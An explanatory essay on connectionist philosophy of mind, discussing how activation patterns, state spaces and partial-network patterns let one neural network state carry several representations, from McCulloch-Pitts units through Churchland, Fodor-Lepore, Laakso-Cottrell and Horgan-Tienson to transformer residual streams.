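# Representations as activation patterns: how one network state can carry several representations at once

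## Units, activation patterns and representations

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain perception, memory and language with such networks. Connectionists treat a representation as a pattern of activity, a particular set of values across many units at one moment, whereas an ordinary computer stores a symbol at an address in memory. Because the same units take part in many patterns, a network's state at one moment may carry several representations at once. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about whether this is possible, and researchers who look for representations inside language models now face the same question.

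Neural network models predate the argument that one network state can carry several representations at once. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that neuron-like elements, connected in the right way, can carry out logical calculations. Interest in such networks collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved how little the simplest ones could learn. It returned in 1986 with a two-volume collection of models by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues.

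### A network of three units

The first illustration in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* is one of McCulloch and Pitts's devices, which has three units and computes "and". Suppose it serves as a draught detector. Unit 1 has the activation value 1 when the front door is open and 0 when it is shut. Unit 2 does the same for the back door. Unit 3 should come on only when both doors are open.

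Each door unit has a connection to unit 3, and each connection has a weight, a number that is positive if the connection excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the receiving unit adds up all the influences on it. Suppose both weights are 6 and unit 3 switches on when its total exceeds a threshold of 9. With both doors open, the total is 6 + 6 = 12, and unit 3 takes the value 1. With one door open, the total is 6, and unit 3 stays at 0. If the threshold were 3, one open door would be enough to switch unit 3 on, so the same connections would compute "or".

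Most networks use a smoother rule than an on-off switch. A common one is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1:

a₃ = 1 / (1 + e^−(6a₁ + 6a₂ − 9))

Unit 3 now has a value of 0.95 when two doors are open and 0.05 when only one is. If the doors are ajar, with values of 0.8 and 0.9, the total is 4.8 + 5.4 − 9 = 1.2, which gives unit 3 a value of 0.77.

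The list (0.8, 0.9, 0.77) gives the activation of every unit in the network at that moment. A list of activations for any chosen set of units is called an activation vector, and the list for all the units is the total state. The three numbers also fix a point in the network's state space, which has one axis for each unit. With the on-off rule, the possible lists are the eight corners of a cube, but the detector settles at only four of them, because the weights and the threshold rule out the rest: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A network of ten thousand units needs ten thousand axes, which nobody can picture, but the same arithmetic gives distances and angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* extends the idea to the brain, whose activity would be one vector with a number for every neuron.

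### What is active and what is only stored

When both doors are shut, the detector's state is (0, 0, 0). The detector still has the rule that two open doors make a draught, but the rule is in its weights and threshold rather than in its state. These stay the same whether the doors are open or shut.

A slightly larger case shows how much can sit in the weights unseen. Take two input units, x₁ and x₂, and two output units that simply add up what reaches them:

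y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
y₂ = 2x₁ − x₂

Let the input (1, 1) stand for one person's face and (1, −1) for another's. The first face produces the output (3, 1), which can serve as the code for the first person's name, and the second produces (1, 3), the code for the second name. The same four weights store both pairings, and each weight contributes to both outputs, so neither name is stored in a particular weight. Neither name is present in the activations until a face is presented.

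In *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the 1986 collection, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart write that in such a memory, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network can re-create them through its connections. Given a partial description (an actor, intelligent, a politician), some units become active, their connections excite others, and the network completes the pattern for the whole person. Remembering is therefore a kind of reconstruction. The reconstructed pattern is a true memory if it is stable because the network went through it before, and a confabulation if it happens to be stable because of everything else in the weights. Hinton and his co-authors add that the person remembering may be unable to tell the two apart.

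A network may store thousands of memories in one set of weights without any two of them ever being active together. Storing many memories in the same weights therefore doesn't explain how a single activation vector can carry several representations at once.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the item inside the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the detector, the vehicle is the value of unit 3, and the content is that both doors are open.

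People who study trained networks often don't distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model, such as a unit or a direction in state space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearer to call the property a feature and the vector that encodes it a feature direction. The distinction also affects how we count representations. "Several representations in one state" might mean several vehicles, each with its own content, or one vehicle with several contents, and an argument for the second does not support the first.

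Not every pattern of activations represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that a pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, meaning that it correlates with it. The system must use that information to perform its task. And it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The detector meets all three conditions if a bell is wired to unit 3. Unit 3's value correlates with the state of the doors, the bell depends on that value, and if the front-door switch sticks, unit 3 comes on and the bell rings although the door is shut.

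Carrying information is too weak a standard for representation. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues note that by that standard a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. They also describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The flip loses no information, so the wearer's visual system carries as much as anyone else's, yet the wearer reaches left for things on the right. On a theory that considers only information, this can't count as misrepresentation. The same problem arises with the detector's sticky switch. Unit 3 still indicates perfectly that both *switches* are on, and the only reason to say that its content was doors is that the bell's job concerns draughts.

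Papers disagree somewhat about the third condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops misrepresentation from the test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), by contrast, argues that a serious theory has to explain why a state has one determinate content when it correlates with many things, and that the explanation should be sought in the later processing that uses the state.

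If correlation were enough for representation, the claim that one state carries several representations would be true but uninteresting. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its response correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so by that standard it plausibly represents all three at once. The claim becomes interesting only when later processing uses these contents and, ideally, can use one without the others. The format of the information also matters. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but they need much more processing before a simple mechanism could extract it.

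### Local and distributed representation

The simplest vehicle for a representation is a single unit. Hinton and colleagues call a representation local when the network has one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Ten units that respond only to one's grandmother would therefore not be a distributed representation of her in this sense, because they take no part in representing anything else.

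With three on-off units, a local scheme can represent only three items, but it can represent any combination of them. For example, (1, 0, 1) means that the first and third are present. A distributed scheme can give each of eight items its own pattern, but (1, 0, 1) then stands for a single item, and there is no longer an obvious way to represent two items together.

The advantage of the distributed scheme is clearest in the chapter's analysis of coarse coding. Suppose n units must encode the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit switches on whenever the dot is inside its own circular zone of radius r. The zones overlap. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and the line crosses every zone whose centre lies within r of it. The number of positions the pattern can distinguish along the line is therefore proportional to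 n × r. Larger zones make the pattern more accurate, even though each unit alone gives a less precise position. In a space of k dimensions the accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1), so for a feature with six parameters, doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

But this works only when few things are present at once. When many dots are close together, each zone contains several of them, and it is no longer possible to tell from the pattern which combination of dots produced it. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a zone should be about as wide as the gap between dots that appear at the same time. There is therefore a trade-off between the efficiency of distributed coding and the ability to represent several things together.

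Networks develop distributed representations without anyone designing them in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English text aloud. Analysis of its hidden units, the layer between input and output, found that vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern across the whole layer rather than a dedicated unit. Some philosophers go further and locate content in the geometry of such patterns, that is, in the distances between them.

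### The total state of a language model

In NETtalk, the hidden layer's activation vector could be called the state, but current language models have no single obvious equivalent. They are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token position, the model holds a vector of d numbers, which starts as a code for the token. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it the standard way to think about these models.

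Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update in two steps. Write hₖ for the vectors after layer k:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)
hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Attention moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of the older kind that works on each position separately. (The equations leave out a rescaling step.) Because each step only adds, the vector at any layer equals the starting code plus everything the layers so far have contributed. With d = 3, a token might start as (1, 0, 2). If attention adds (0, 1, −1) and the MLP adds (0.5, 0, 0), the result is (1.5, 1, 1).

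The total state of a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per vector, working on a text of 1,000 tokens, includes 640 million residual-stream values, plus the activations inside the layers. Barez and colleagues treat the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs as separate activation spaces. Inside an MLP, a function like the sigmoid above acts on each unit separately, so the individual units matter to the computation. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so a "unit" there is little more than a coordinate. "The network's state" is therefore ambiguous unless the layer, the position and the part of the model are specified.

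Some newer transformers have several residual streams side by side. In *mHC* (2025), these streams mix from layer to layer under a constraint that keeps signals from growing out of control. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes the state at one position as a table of n vectors, which the model combines into a single vector for each layer to work on and then expands again. Most existing methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream. By November 2026, experiments in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) had given different streams different training objectives.

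Fixing the layer, the position and the stream leaves one vector, but it does not explain what makes that vector several representations rather than one. The list (1.5, 1, 1) was the sum of three contributions, but other contributions could have produced the same numbers, and the list does not show how to separate them. Hinton and colleagues described a version of this problem in 1986. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, it is hard to represent a chimpanzee and an onion at the same time.

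## How a position in state space can carry meaning

To decide whether one activation vector carries two representations, we first need to know when two activation vectors carry the same representation. There are four common answers, which people often confuse: a representation is a point in state space, a vector with a direction and a length, a region, or a position relative to other points. These answers conflict even in simple cases. Paul Churchland's dispute with Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the longest philosophical dispute about state spaces, was partly about which answer Churchland had in mind.

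### When two patterns count as the same representation

Suppose two units in a colour-recognising network take the values (3, 4) for a red sample and (4, 3) for an orange one. One way to measure how alike the patterns are is the distance between them, the length of the straight line that joins the two points:

√((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Another is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two points as seen from the origin, where every unit is at zero. Multiply the patterns unit by unit, add the products, and divide by the two lengths (here both are 5):

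(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.

Applying the same change to both patterns can alter the distance between them, their cosine, or neither. If every activation doubles, the patterns become (6, 8) and (8, 6). The distance doubles to 2.83 and the cosine stays at 0.96. If every activation instead falls by 3, they become (0, 1) and (1, 0). The distance is still 1.41, but the cosine drops from 0.96 to 0 because it depends on where zero is. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4) and changes neither measure.

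Whether red still has the same representation after each change depends on how we define a representation. For the third row of the table, suppose the next layer treats a pattern as red whenever unit 2 is more active than unit 1.

| What the representation is | All doubled: (6, 8) | All lowered by 3: (0, 1) | Quarter turn: (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point | Different | Different | Different |
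| A vector whose direction gives the content and whose length gives the strength | Same, twice as strong | Different | Different |
| The region where unit 2 exceeds unit 1 | Same | Same | Same, but orange now counts as red too |
| A position relative to the other patterns | Same, if only proportions matter | Same | Same |

The last row holds only because the change applies to every pattern. If red alone moved to (6, 8), its position relative to orange would change. The region row assumes that the next layer stays unchanged. If that layer's weights turned along with the patterns, the layer would again distinguish red from orange.

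Treating a representation as an exact point is hard to defend, because the slightest noise would then change what the network represents. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, defends the view that representations are regions of state space. After training, the patterns in a hidden layer often fall into clusters, and Shea takes these clusters to be the vehicles of content. Nearby points give the next layer nearly the same input, so the network tends to respond to them in similar ways. An untrained network has random weights and no such clusters, so on this view its hidden layer has no representations. A later section examines the vector reading, which is common in work on language models.

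In networks with feedback, a region of state space can be defined by how the network behaves. *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (Van Gelder, 1991) describes processing as a path through state space. Some networks settle into a resting state, and the starting points that lead to the same resting state form a region called its basin of attraction. A position on such a path isn't a component of the network. Van Gelder compares it to a car engine's revolutions per minute, which can't be removed the way a carburettor can.

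### Churchland's state-space semantics

Churchland proposed that a pattern gets its content from its position in a space of learned similarities. In his earlier writings, that content depended on what each axis of the space represented. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes a colour space in which each axis codes for a range of wavelengths, and a colour's position along the axes gives its content. By 1998 Churchland had improved the proposal so that individual units no longer had to stand for anything. Shea quotes him as saying that a point's content depends on its position "relative to all of the other contentful points within that space", together with its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

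The case for this version rests on how training changes the distances between hidden patterns. Before training, these distances have little to do with the task. Training changes the weights until inputs that need the same response produce patterns that later layers can group together, which usually brings those patterns close to one another. A new input that resembles the old ones then produces a pattern near theirs and gets the right response. The similarities between patterns therefore help explain why the network succeeds on examples it has never met, which a list of its weights would not make clear, so they are more than a convenient description imposed by an observer.

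One of Churchland's examples was a face-recognition network built by Garrison Cottrell and a colleague. It had 4,096 inputs, one for each pixel of a small photograph, and 256 hidden units. Its training set contained 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures without faces. Townsend reports that it then identified 98% of new photographs of the same people and judged the sex of strangers correctly about 80% of the time. The activation patterns of its hidden units fell into a face region and a non-face region, and the face region divided into male and female parts. Churchland also emphasized each category's prototype, the average of its points. A face close to the prototype was typical, and the distance between two prototypes reflected how different the categories were.

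The theory also fits the findings that people tend to agree about how similar things are, recognise a word faster after a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others. We would expect all three if concepts were places in a space and similar concepts were close together.

### Fodor and Lepore's objection

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore asked how this could work for two different people. Their argument has four premises:

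1. On Churchland's theory, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same state space.
2. Two people have the same state space only if its dimensions are the same for both.
3. The dimensions that matter are properties, such as redness or the width of a nose, so two dimensions are the same only if they stand for the same property.
4. Whether two dimensions stand for the same property is a question about whether they have the same content.

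We can therefore compare positions only if we already know when contents are the same, which is what we were trying to explain.

Fodor and Lepore developed the point in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). If one dimension of a space of faces is the width of the nose, and we replace it with the weight of the face's owner, faces that look alike will no longer be close together. Distances therefore mean something only once we have chosen the dimensions, and the theory needs to explain what makes one choice right. The dimensions can't get their content from positions in some further space, because that space would have dimensions that need content too, and so on without end.

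The third premise describes Churchland's earlier view well, since each axis there stands for a property. It is much less clear that the premise applies to the later view. If content depends on where points lie relative to one another, the axes may only be a way to specify the points' positions.

### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, rejected the second premise. They argued that two spaces don't need the same dimensions, or even the same number of dimensions, as long as the points in one have the same relative distances between them as the points in the other.

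Their method can be illustrated by adding a blue sample, with the pattern (4, −3), to the colour example. The distances are 1.41 between red and orange, 7.07 between red and blue, and 6 between orange and blue. A second network might have a single hidden unit that takes the value 0 for red, 0.2 for orange and 1 for blue, which gives distances of 0.2, 1 and 0.8 in the same order. The two lists have a correlation of about 0.998, although one network has twice as many units as the other and no unit in either stands for a colour. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space does not change its distances, and scaling all the distances equally does not change the correlation.

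Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The first code gave 12 measurements of light at different wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1. The second gave the same measurements as 96 ones and zeros, and the third turned each measurement into a bump of activity across several units. The fourth was the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, which carried some information about colour because the list was in colour order.

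Five networks learned each code, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. Laakso and Cottrell then computed the distance between every two of the 627 samples in each network's hidden layer, which gave a list of 196,251 distances per network, and correlated the lists between networks. Correlations were above 0.87 for networks that had learned the same code and above 0.8 across the three codes based on light. They were somewhat lower between the networks trained on those three codes and the ones trained on list numbers.

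A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. The others correlated closely whatever their size, with an average of 0.934 both for networks trained on the light measurements and for those trained on list numbers. Correlations between the hidden layers and the inputs averaged only 0.23 and 0.33, so the hidden layers were not just copying the inputs. A fuller version followed in 2000. According to Shea, it ranked the pairs of samples from closest to furthest apart and compared the rankings, which were again very similar across networks with three or more hidden units.

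This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at nearly the same arrangement. The evidence about different "species" is weaker than the first experiment suggests. Two of the light-based codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the code of ones and zeros already correlated with both at about 0.6. The list numbers were the only code that was very different from the others, and in the second experiment the correlation between networks trained on them and networks trained on light was about 0.3, no better than the match between a hidden layer and its own inputs. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it.

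All the networks also had to produce the same five labels, which alone can create a good deal of agreement between them. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) found in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* that learning to categorise shrinks the distances within a category and stretches those between categories. In the extreme case, every sample of a colour falls on one point and the five points are equally far apart. There are then only two distances, and any two such networks have a correlation of exactly 1. That correlation would show only that the networks sort the samples alike, which we already knew from their outputs, and not whether orange-looking reds lie nearer to yellow than other reds do.

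Distances have another weakness as a guide to content. If we multiply the activation of the first unit in the colour example by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives exactly the same input, so the network behaves in the same way. But orange, at (40, 3), is now 6 from blue and about 10 from red, whereas before it was much closer to red. If content depended on raw distance, this change would alter what the network represents without altering anything it does. Shea suggests measuring how much difference a step in state space makes to the next layer, so that a large step would count for little if it had little effect on that layer. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation does not adjust for this.

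### Does the same structure mean the same content?

Fodor and Lepore replied that the experiment answered a different question from theirs. The dimensions of a state space are units or neurons, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property that a concept's owner takes things to have. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell had at best shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore compared this to showing how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, which answers a reasonable question but not one about meaning.

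Their example is the concept of a rock. Suppose one person places things on only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person has the same three and puts rocks in the same place on each, but also has a dimension for how alive things are and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. The smaller space fits perfectly inside the larger, yet it would be odd to conclude that the two people have the same concept of a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection by Francisco Calvo Garzón. If two people know very different things about their grandmothers, and everything they know affects the position of the concept, their concepts of a grandmother will be far apart.

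Shea thinks the reply misses its target because it still treats each unit as a semantic dimension. Networks with five and ten hidden units can sort the same samples into the same clusters, and if clusters are the vehicles, the extra units needn't add any content. Shea concedes that Churchland invited the misunderstanding by saying in 1998 that he stood by his earlier answers. The argument does show that a difference in the number of units isn't enough to make contents differ. But in Shea's own theory, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its samples share. Distances in state space help to identify the clusters but don't determine what they represent. High agreement on Laakso and Cottrell's measure would be strong evidence that networks trained on the same samples share content, but networks could share content without it.

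Distances alone can't determine what each position means. If red, yellow, green and blue are at the corners of a square, in that order, a quarter turn can move yellow to where red was without changing any distance between corners. The distances therefore don't show which corner is red. Laakso and Cottrell didn't face this problem, because they knew which sample had produced each point and paired the points accordingly. Churchland also had an answer in the other half of his theory, which concerned causal relations to the environment.

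Fodor and Lepore anticipated that answer. If causal contact with red things can give a representation its content, they asked, why can't contact with dogs do the same for the representation of a dog? Position would then play no part in fixing content. I don't think a defender of state spaces has to resist this objection very hard. Causes can settle what a pattern is about, while its position explains how the network uses it, for instance why the network treats a new breed of dog like familiar ones. This claims less than Churchland did, since similarity of position no longer amounts to similarity of meaning.

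They also objected that similarity is the wrong relation for a theory of meaning, however one measures it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is only in a coma. Someone who wants a diamond may refuse a very good imitation. Shea answers that a theory based on similarity can still allow for identical contents as the limiting case, even if two networks hardly ever reach it. That seems right, but it leaves open how similar two contents must be before we can use one to explain what a person with the other will do.

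### Do separately trained networks converge?

The agreement between Laakso and Cottrell's networks might have been specific to colour. Townsend trained a wide range of small networks on several colour tasks and found consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour. In networks that classified faces, the relations between face categories varied from one network to another and did not always follow any intuitive resemblance. These networks could still classify the faces accurately, so good performance on a task doesn't guarantee a particular geometry.

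Neuroscientists use much the same method, called representational similarity analysis. As *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can directly compare different animals, or a brain area and a layer of an artificial network. The method now has many rivals. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes a literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and names centred kernel alignment, another way of comparing geometries, as the usual choice in machine learning. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) treats it as an open question whether systems with similar representations also behave alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that a high similarity score can mislead researchers about mechanism, especially when the stimuli are complex.

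*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared geometry, because the data all come from the same world. In one test, the researchers took captioned pictures and checked whether the pictures nearest to a given picture in a vision model had the captions nearest to its caption in a language model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the best scores were only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and the paper leaves open whether this reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

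Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that scores on common similarity measures rise as models get deeper or wider, even without any real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Image and text models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match. This gives Churchland's theory some support, since it suggests that different learners find the same things similar, but it is much less than the match of distances that Laakso and Cottrell had proposed as the test of shared content.

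The match can be far closer between models of text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a system to translate one model's vectors for pieces of text into another model's, without any examples of two vectors for the same text. For some pairs of models, the translations had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct vectors. Laakso and Cottrell needed to know which sample produced each point, but this system recovered the pairing from the geometry alone. Real language is evidently much less symmetrical than a square of four colours, so there are few ways to lay one model's space over another's.

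Even so, a good fit between two spaces can pair the wrong contents. If one model learned from our books and another learned from the books of a mirror-image world, where most people write with the left hand and have their hearts on the right, the two spaces would have the same shape. A translator that relied on shape alone would match our "right" with their "left", because each names the side of most people's writing hand, even though the two words name opposite sides.

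## Representations over part of a network

Laakso and Cottrell's networks processed one colour at a time, so the whole hidden-layer pattern could represent a single colour sample. A network that represents the fact that chimpanzees like onions has to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time. The simplest way to do this is to give each its own group of units. Each representation is then an activation vector over some of the units, and the network's total state can contain several such vectors.

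### One state, two representations

Horgan and Tienson (1992), in *Levels of description in nonclassical cognitive science*, describe a mind at three levels adapted from David Marr. Cognitive states, such as beliefs, are at the top. Mathematical states, which in a network are activation vectors, are in the middle, and the physical states of neurons or chips are at the bottom. A state realises another at the level above when being in the first is a way of being in the second, and one cognitive state can have many different realisers. A total cognitive state is everything the system has in mind at one moment. It sometimes consists of several cognitive states that occur together, perhaps in different subsystems.

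Take a network of four units whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Units 1 and 2 carry representation A, the pattern (0.9, 0.2), which stands for chimpanzees. Units 3 and 4 carry representation B, the pattern (0.3, 0.8), which stands for onions. The state

(0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8)

contains both patterns. It is one point in a four-dimensional space, so one point realises two representations.

Every point whose first two coordinates are 0.9 and 0.2 realises A, whatever the values of units 3 and 4. If (0.7, 0.1) on units 3 and 4 stands for bananas, for example, then (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) realises A and also represents bananas. Horgan and Tienson note that fixing the value of one unit in a network of n units leaves a region of n − 1 dimensions. Fixing k units leaves n − k dimensions. Since A fixes two of the four units, the points that realise it form a flat two-dimensional sheet.

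Real activations are noisy, so each value needs some leeway. If 0.1 either way is close enough, A covers every point with a₁ between 0.8 and 1 and a₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, whatever a₃ and a₄ are. This thickens the sheet into a slab that is thin in two directions, spans the whole space in the other two, and fills 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the space. B's slab is the same size but restricts a₃ and a₄ instead. The two slabs overlap in a small box that fills 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the space, and any state in that box realises both representations.

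About 92% of the space lies in neither slab. Horgan and Tienson similarly expect that only a small share of a mind's possible states realise any cognitive state, so a network needs some mechanism, such as a competition that one pattern wins, to make it settle into those that do. They also hold that a point never realises more than one total cognitive state, which is compatible with the example because A and B together make up a single total state.

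Spreading a representation over more units leaves fewer units for others. In a network of 10,000 units, a pattern over 100 of them leaves 9,900 free. A pattern over all 10,000 confines the network to one small neighbourhood of its state space, and a different pattern over the same units would have to replace it. Horgan and Tienson describe this as a kind of inversion, in which the more widely a representation spreads over the physical network, the more local it is in state space. They count this as an advantage because the network can then use fine differences between neighbouring regions, but it also limits the network's capacity to represent several things at once.

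### Separate, overlapping and nested groups of units

Hinton and colleagues used separate groups of units to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time. An agent module holds the pattern for whoever does the liking, and a patient module holds the pattern for what they like. A third group can hold the pattern for the relationship and control how the first two affect each other. Either module can hold the pattern for any item, so within a module the representations are still distributed, and only the role has a fixed place. (How the network could recognise a chimpanzee in one module as the same animal as a chimpanzee in the other is part of the problem of binding.)

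Under this arrangement, some things should be easy to represent together and others hard. Hinton and colleagues suggest that two mental images are alternative patterns in one module, whereas an image and the structure of a sentence belong to different modules. Two images would therefore need the same units, while an image and a sentence structure could be represented at the same time.

Groups of units can also overlap, or lie one inside another. Suppose units 1 to 3 of a six-unit network have the pattern (1, 0, 1) for every ape, and units 4 to 6 distinguish the species:

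| Animal | Units 1 to 3 | Units 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Gorilla | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Gibbon | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ape pattern is part of the chimpanzee pattern, so when the chimpanzee pattern is active, the network represents both a chimpanzee and an ape. A more general type fixes fewer units and so covers more of the state space. "Ape" fixes three units and leaves three free, and its region contains the points for all three species. Hinton and colleagues add that a different but overlapping set of units might have the same pattern for all pets, so one animal could belong to several types at the same time.

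What the network learns about one animal also affects other animals whose patterns share active units with it. Suppose that when the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adds 0.1 to the connection from each active unit to a "likes onions" unit. The chimpanzee pattern has four active units, so it now sends 0.4. The gorilla pattern shares two of them, units 1 and 3, so it sends 0.2 even though the network has learned nothing about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons don't like onions and takes 0.05 off each of the connections from units 1 and 3, the gorilla total falls to 0.1 and the chimpanzee total to 0.3. Further training can restore the chimpanzee total through units 4 and 5, which the gorilla pattern doesn't use. People revise their guesses in much the same way. When they hear that other apes dislike onions, they conclude that only chimpanzees like them.

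Some complex contents don't divide among units like this. Horgan and Tienson's main example is a network by George Berg that reads a sentence word by word and builds a representation of its grammatical structure. The representation uses every unit in the same group, however complicated the sentence is, and no smaller group within it represents a phrase. The phrases therefore aren't parts of the pattern in the way that the ape pattern is part of the chimpanzee pattern. Another part of the network recovers them by turning the whole pattern into patterns for the sentence's main parts, then splitting each of those again. The error was typically between 1% and 8%, both on the thousand sentences in the training set and on a thousand new ones.

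### Do rules for units fix rules for representations?

If a representation occupies only part of the network's state, what happens next may depend on the rest. Suppose a fifth unit in the chimpanzee-and-onion network comes on whenever a₁ − a₃ is greater than 0.5. With chimpanzees and onions, the difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the unit comes on. With chimpanzees and bananas, it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the unit stays off. The rule about activations has no exceptions, but the rule "if chimpanzees are represented, unit 5 comes on" does. Adding onions to the condition removes only some of them, because both representations can be present when a₁ is as low as 0.8 and a₃ is as high as 0.4, a difference of only 0.4.

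Horgan and Tienson think that human thought uses structured representations, much like sentences, but that only "soft" laws connect them. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator will usually go and get it. A stroke on the way would be an exception, but not one that psychology has to explain. Staying because they don't want to miss the conversation would be a psychological exception, and Horgan and Tienson hold that no list of such exceptions is ever complete.

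Horgan and Tienson suggest how a network might work without exact rules for its representations. A classical program would choose an action by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results and comparing the totals. In their network, all the beliefs and desires act at once, much as planets pull on one another, and the network settles on the best action without going through those steps. In *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), they call these influences cognitive forces, which depend on physical forces in the network but aren't identical to them. Dietrich, in *Dynamic Systems and Paradise Regained*, objects that a cognitive force is only a metaphor and that every connectionist model so far has been a computation. The first objection is fair, but it concerns how representations change, and the account of how one state realises several representations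 doesn't rely on forces.

Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, argues that no connectionist network could have representations without exact rules. The Syntactic Argument, which Horgan and Tienson had themselves stated in 1988 in order to answer it, has two premises:

1. Exact rules determine how the activation of each unit depends on the others.
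2. Exact rules determine which patterns realise which representations.

Together, Aizawa argues, these give exact rules that lead from one representation to the next.

Aizawa's example has two input units and two output units, each of which is either on or off. Each of the four input patterns can lead to any of the four output patterns, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible networks. In the network below, the output 00 means "do not start fleeing" and the other outputs mean "start fleeing". The last two columns show two ways to assign contents to the inputs.

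| Input | Output | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | No dog | No dog |
| 01 | 11 | Dog | No dog |
| 10 | 11 | Dog | Dog |
| 11 | 11 | Dog | Dog |

Under the first assignment, the network obeys two rules: if there is no dog, do not start fleeing, and if there is a dog, start fleeing. Both rules follow from the unit rules and the assignment, as Aizawa says they must.

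Horgan and Tienson's reply relies on one representation being able to have many realisers. Suppose a network goes into state C when it receives A and into state D when it receives B, and C and D are incompatible. Two copies of the network trained from different random weights might both do this, yet one might go into C and the other into D when given A and B together. Tienson told Aizawa that they meant this in the strong sense that there may be no fact about what a network will do with A and B.

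Aizawa answers that there is always such a fact and that the rules can allow for several realisers. In the table's second assignment, two patterns mean "no dog" but lead to different outputs, so the rule becomes "if there is no dog, start fleeing or do not start fleeing". Aizawa counts this rule as exceptionless, since one or the other always happens.

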